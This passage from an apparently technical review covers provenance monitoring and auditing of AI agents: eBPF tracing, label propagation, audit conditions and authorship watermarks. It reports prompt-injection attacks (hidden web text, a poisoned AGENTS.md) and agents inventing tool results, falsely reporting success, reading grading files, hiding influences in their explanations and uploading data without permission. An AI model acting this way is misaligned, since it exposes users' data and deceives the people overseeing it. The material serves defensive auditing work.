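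Standard MCP is moving such records out of the protocol. Its July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) marks the built-in logging feature for removal and recommends writing logs to standard error or using OpenTelemetry, a common standard for collecting logs and traces from many programs. A gateway that handles only MCP messages won't receive those records, so someone has to collect them separately and match them to the tool calls.

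Even a cooperative tool may be able to add little to the record of `run_tests.sh`. `run_command` starts a shell and waits for its exit code, but it doesn't track which programs the shell started or which files they changed. Those details have to come from the operating system of the machine where the script ran.

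## Connecting an agent's instructions to its effects

The operating system's records of `run_tests.sh` can list its processes and files, but they don't include the rounding error that the agent was supposed to fix, which is described in the agent's exchange with its language model. Several recent monitoring systems try to join the two kinds of record so that an investigator can trace a file or network connection back to the instruction that led to it.

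### Matching by process, time and text

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe a monitor that needs no changes to the agent's code. An agent usually reaches its model over an encrypted connection. AgentSight attaches eBPF programs to the functions in the encryption library that send and receive data, where the text is readable. Other eBPF programs record kernel events such as new processes, opened files and network connections. To keep the volume down, AgentSight collects only events from the agent's process and its descendants. It then uses three clues to link a reply from the model to the events that followed:

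- **Process lineage:** the event came from a process that the agent started, or from a descendant of one.
- **Time:** the event came shortly after the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Matching text:** a filename, web address or command in the reply also appears in the arguments of a system call.

If the agent had started the tool server for the test run on the developer's own machine, the shell that runs the script would fit all three clues. If a test contacted the payment company 20 seconds later, the connection would fall outside the time window, but its process would descend from that shell, so lineage could still link the connection to the reply. Lineage helps less when one long-running process handles many tool calls, because it identifies the process but not the call. If something else had started the server, or the server were on another machine, AgentSight wouldn't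 collect its events.

A second language model then reads the joined events and reports anything suspicious. In one case study, Zheng and colleagues told an agent to download and build a program. The project's instructions led to a web page with hidden text, which the agent followed, sending the machine's account list to another server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal. The other case studies involved an agent that kept repeating a failed web search and six coding agents that delayed each other by locking files. These cases show that the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues did not measure how often it links an event to the wrong reply.

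In a test of AgentSight's overhead, three programming tasks were each run three times with it and three times without it. The tasks took between 0.4% and 4.9% longer with AgentSight, or 2.9% longer on average.

### Labels that outlast the agent

All three clues can fail when an effect is delayed. An agent might add an hourly job to the machine's scheduler and then exit. When the scheduler runs the job, the new process is not a descendant of the agent, and the time window has already closed.

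Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, solve this by attaching a label to whatever the agent touches:

1. AgentLoupe captures the model traffic in the same way as AgentSight. When a process sends a new, independent prompt, AgentLoupe gives it a new number, which serves as the label.
2. A new process inherits the label of its parent.
3. When a labeled process writes to a file, the file gets the label.
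4. When another process opens or runs that file, the label passes to that process.
5. Labels also pass through sockets, from the process that sends data to the one that receives it.

The hourly job's script would carry the label of the prompt that led the agent to write it. The scheduler's process would get that label from the script, and the log would record the same label for any connection the process made.

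Labels can also spread too far, the dependency explosion that earlier provenance systems faced. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label with each independent prompt and blocking some transfers, such as an older label replacing a newer one. It records a link in the log for each blocked transfer. Users can also set labels to expire, but this could lose a real connection between an instruction and its effect if the effect came after the label expired.

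Bao and colleagues call the resulting association definitive because every event carries its label, so nobody has to guess from timing. That is true of the label, but it shows, for example, only that a labeled process opened a file, not whether anything in the file affected what the process did next.

Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two staged attacks. In one, an agent installed an hourly job that connected to an attacker's machine. In the other, one session wrote a malicious command into `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions, and a later session ran it in response to an ordinary request. AgentLoupe traced both effects to the exchanges that caused them. Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it would have missed these links, but they don't report running it on either attack. They acknowledge that they haven't measured how often AgentLoupe adds a false link or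 misses a real one.

AgentLoupe's overhead was 4.5% for exploring a code repository, 8.0% for writing code and 7.7% for compiling a program. AgentSight's was 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7% on the same machine. With label copying turned off, AgentLoupe's overhead fell to 3.1% or less, so most of its overhead comes from the labels.

### Tracking causes without inferring intent

*Agent-Warden* also follows effects through files, but it doesn't capture model traffic or try to infer what anyone intended. Each process or file x has a marker m(x), which is 1 if x has a causal link to the monitored agent and 0 otherwise. When an event carries influence from x to y, the marker of y becomes

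m(y) ∨ m(x)

which is 1 if either marker was 1. Influence passes from a process to its children and to the files it writes, and from a file to the processes that read it. Only successful operations count. Influence also passes from a process to its parent when the process ends, even if the parent never uses its output. The developers accept some false links from this rule so that short-lived helper processes stay connected to the agent.

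In a test by Agent-Warden's developers, an agent's script wrote a temporary file, another process renamed it, and an unrelated program later read it. Langfuse, a tool that records what an agent application reports about itself, could not trace the chain of events past the file. Agent-Warden found every expected link in all 120 runs, 30 for each of its two versions on each of two machines. This is good evidence that the code applies its rules reliably. But the developers wrote the scenario to produce these links, so the test doesn't measure how many false links would appear during ordinary work.

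| | AgentSight | AgentLoupe | Agent-Warden |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an effect leads back to | A reply from the model | A numbered prompt | The monitored agent |
| Delayed effects in unrelated processes | Not linked | Linked through files and sockets | Linked through files |
| Test | Three case studies | Two staged attacks | One scripted scenario, 120 runs |
| Accuracy | Not measured | Not measured | Every expected link found, false links not counted |
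| Added running time | 0.4–4.9% | 4.5–8.0% | 0.2–3.5% |

The overheads are only roughly comparable because they come from different workloads. Agent-Warden's figures are also lower partly because it doesn't cover io_uring, pipes, network connections or files changed through memory.

Accuracy figures are often missing in this field. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' evidence and actions, found no benchmark in its catalog that tests a complete provenance chain.

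### Request, reason, call and effect

A joined log contains sentences that seem to explain the system calls beside them. What they prove depends on who wrote them and what they are about. The test run has four parts, each with its own evidence:

| Part | In the test run | Where to find it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | "Fix the rounding error" | The user's message | Why the user wanted this |
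| Model's stated reason | "I'll run the tests to check the fix" | The model's reply | What else influenced the model |
| Executed call | `sh ./run_tests.sh` | The program that received the call | What the script did |
| Effect | A payment through the real account | Kernel records and the payment company | Whether anyone wanted it |

A correct link between the request and the payment shows that one led to the other, but not that the developer authorized the payment. The developer asked for a fix to a rounding error, which plainly didn't authorize a payment. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents, makes the same distinction. The runtime's records connect a model call to the operations that followed, but the paper doesn't claim that the user's intent caused them.

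The call that the model writes can also differ from the one that runs. Several layers of software handle a command before it reaches its program, and each may interpret quotation marks or backslashes differently. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, measured this by replaying commands that six developers' agents had issued on Windows over 11 weeks, with the receiving program replaced by one that only reported what reached it. Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0% of the calls that were long or contained certain kinds of code, which is about 2.8% of all Bash calls. When the change merged pairs of backslashes, the wrong action usually ran without a reported error.

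On Linux, commands that the agent software passed straight to the shell always arrived unchanged, including more than 161,000 from two outside developers. The problem therefore comes from how the software starts the shell. In a separate test on Windows, 13 models each wrote a correct command to save a code change with a given message. Only one of the 39 runs saved the right message, and in 19 the agent reported success anyway. A log made before the command is altered contains only what the model wrote, so an investigator also needs a record of the command as it was received.

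### Wrong arguments and invented results

A tool call can reach the tool exactly as written and still refer to the wrong thing. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, studied the effects of such errors with simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. After the model wrote its first tool call, the test software replaced one argument with a wrong value that the tool would accept, such as Manchester instead of London. Gurram compared each altered run with a normal run of the same task by the same model, 1,085 pairs in all.

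The share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Among the 376 pairs in which the altered run made at least one call and had none rejected, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Agents seldom noticed the wrong value, and in 157 of the 286 cases where a right answer became wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the correct one.

A gateway's log of such a run would look normal, with a valid call for Manchester's weather and an accurate reply. The error shows only when someone compares the call's argument with the user's request for London. This is a strong practical reason to keep user requests and tool calls together, and the comparison doesn't require trusting the model's explanation.

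Gurram inserted the errors deliberately, so the results show how much damage a wrong argument does, not how often agents produce one. The models tested, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old. When three language models judged the answers, the measured increase was 2.5 percentage points instead of 22, because they compared the answers with task descriptions rather than the tools' data. Gurram had used such judges in earlier versions of the paper and has withdrawn several claims that relied on them.

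The same study counted runs with invented tool results, meaning that the agent received no tool output but its answer reported a result or action that would have required a tool. The rate ranged from 0% to 42.5% across models. Most of these cases occurred because the test software let a model write a tool call and a final answer in one reply, then accepted the answer without making the call. One model called tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% through its own tool-calling interface. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often agents in general invent results.

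They do show why a gateway's log is useful alongside the conversation. The conversation may contain a tool call and a plausible result when the gateway has no entry for either. If every call must pass through the gateway, and the gateway hasn't lost any records, the missing entry is good evidence that the call never took place. A false success reply is harder to detect because the gateway has an entry for the call.

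### What a stated reason is worth

An explanation can still change how an investigator understands an effect. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case that OpenAI disclosed. An agent that had already found the right data uploaded it, without permission, to a public text-sharing site because it needed a web address to cite. System call records would show data going to a public site, which looks like a leak. Knowing the agent's reason makes theft a much less likely explanation and suggests a different remedy, although the data was just as public.

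Ordinary programs rarely leave a comparable record. The backup program that copied the engineering drawings might log "backup complete", but it would not record why the employee started it. To use an agent, the employee would have to put the task into words. The agent would often also comment on its steps before the upload, so nobody could have made up those comments afterward as an excuse.

How much an instruction reveals about the user's purpose depends on its wording. A thief is far more likely than someone making a company backup to write "Copy the drawings to my own account before I leave," so that instruction would be strong evidence of theft. Either person could write "Back up the drawings to the new account," and a careful thief would choose that wording. Agents leave more readable evidence of purpose than ordinary programs do, but the evidence is most reliable when the user had no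 reason to hide anything.

The model produces its own explanation in the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing ensures that the explanation mentions whatever determined the tool call. Researchers have tested this by adding a hint to a question. If the model's answer changes, the hint influenced it. *Mind the GAP: Text Safety Does Not Transfer to Tool-Call Safety in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which models that had used a hint often mentioned it in fewer than 20% of cases. An explanation can also contradict the action. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) reports episodes in which an agent refused a harmful request in its text while attempting to carry it out.

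Sometimes the captured traffic doesn't include the model's reasoning, and a monitor that reads the traffic can't recover it. Many models run on their provider's servers, and the provider decides what to send back. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports a May 2026 check of several providers, in which OpenAI returned summaries of its models' reasoning and some of Anthropic's models left the reasoning out by default. Bühler and colleagues note that some providers return it encrypted.

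A transcript that the audited agent writes about itself is not independent evidence, as *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out.

An investigator should therefore treat a stated reason like a witness's statement, checking it against the request, the executed call and the effect, and believing it more if they fit. Observing the system directly can also reveal actions that need explaining. Bühler and colleagues recorded the system calls and network traffic of agents working on 77 tasks. They found that in 7% of the tasks that passed every test in all three runs, the agent had read the files used for grading. The system calls show that the agent opened those files, and its text might help explain why.

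An investigator can also test an explanation by running the task again with something removed. *Agent libOS* describes AttriGuard, a system that uses such reruns to judge whether a tool call came from the user's request or from untrusted content. In AgentSight's case study, an investigator could remove the hidden text from the web page. If the agent then stopped sending the account list, the hidden text was probably the cause. Models don't always behave the same way twice, so one rerun would not be enough.

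### Five conditions for an audit

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, approach the problem from the verdict that an auditor has to reach. They write it as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the action, c its context, ν whether it complied with a policy, r who or what was responsible, and σ the protection of the record against changes. Each part requires its own condition:

| Condition | Auditor's question | Example of a failure |
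|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log has a database query but not its arguments |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It leaves out an earlier attempt that a policy check blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | It has no field for a required approval |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the agent that made a call but not the one that delegated the task |
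| Evidence integrity | Can the record be trusted? | Someone could edit an entry without leaving a trace |

*Auditable Agents* allows three answers to the policy question: the action complied, it violated the policy, or the records are insufficient to decide. The paper proves that if a policy depends on a field missing from all the relevant records, they are always insufficient, however many events the log holds. For example, AgentLoupe could trace a payment to a prompt, but nobody could check whether the payment followed a rule requiring a manager's approval unless the approval was also recorded.

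The conditions are a useful checklist, but they hardly address whether a record was accurate when it was made. The accompanying measures mostly test whether the right fields are present and whether anyone could have changed them later. A wrapper that lost an argument race could log a false pathname in a complete, signed entry, and that entry would still do well on both tests.

*Auditable Agents* uses Aegis, a program that checks and logs tool calls before they run, to show that such records are practical. Aegis produced signed records and added 8.3 milliseconds to a typical call. The paper's evidence comes from tools its own researchers developed, and they haven't yet audited a single system against all five conditions.

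### Recovering authorship when the logs are gone

*Auditable Agents* also asks what an auditor can do without logs, for example when several agents have written a report together and someone has pasted it into an email. It draws on an experiment by Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*. Their method has to be in place before the agents write anything:

1. Each agent has a secret key. As its model chooses words, the software slightly changes their probabilities in a pattern that depends on the key.
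2. An auditor who holds all the keys scores each short stretch of the final text against each one. The score of agent a at position t is f(t, a) = (1/w) × the sum of a's scores for the next w tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word.
3. Where the lead of the best-matching agent shifts, the auditor marks a boundary, and then assigns each section to the agent that fits it best.

With four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Language models given only the text assigned less than 33% correctly.

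The researchers then tested whether this helps to find the agent responsible for a failure, using conversations in which people had already identified that agent. Three existing methods picked the right agent in 35% to 54% of cases when the agents' names were included, 0% to 4% when they were removed, and 22% to 24% when they were recovered from the text. Recovering the names therefore restored roughly half of the lost accuracy, but most of the answers were still wrong.

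The method recovers who wrote each part of a text. If an agent wrote "I have uploaded the drawings", its signal could show which agent wrote that, but not whether the upload took place or where the drawings went. The method also relies on agents being honest, and heavy rewriting gradually removes the signal.

### Privacy and the cost of keeping conversations

Conversations with an agent can be much more revealing than system call records, because an agent often sends the text of the files it reads to its model. The captured traffic may therefore include customer records, private messages and passwords. AgentSight and AgentLoupe also pass their joined logs to a language model for analysis, which creates another copy of the data if an outside provider runs the model.

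Storage can also grow quickly. Many model services don't store the conversation between requests, so the agent resends all of it each time. If each of 100 exchanges adds 10 KB, the full conversation is 1 MB, but the requests together contain about 50 MB. Storing each message once avoids most of this duplication, although the log must still record which messages went into each request.

*Auditable Agents* treats privacy and cost as limits on how to design the records. It acknowledges that full audit records can conflict with laws such as the EU's GDPR, which require organizations to collect no more personal data than they need. It suggests recording selectively, redacting, encrypting, or replacing some of the text with hashes, but acknowledges that it hasn't established which of these measures would keep the records good enough for an audit.

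What to keep depends on the questions an auditor may have to answer. To check a rule that customer data must not leave the company without approval, an auditor needs the type of data, the destination and the approval, and a log can hold all three without any of the conversation. The auditor needs the text of the conversation to find out why the agent sent the data. A company could keep the structured fields for years and the conversations for a few weeks, under tighter access. If it also kept a hash of each conversation, an auditor could later confirm that a surviving copy was unaltered, but could not recover a deleted one.

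Some checks can run where the data already is. For the Linux part of their study, Yang and colleagues ran their comparison on the machine the developers used, with the developers' consent. Only the results left the machine, with coded user and session names and no command text. These results were enough to count the calls that had changed, but not to find out later what a particular command had been for.
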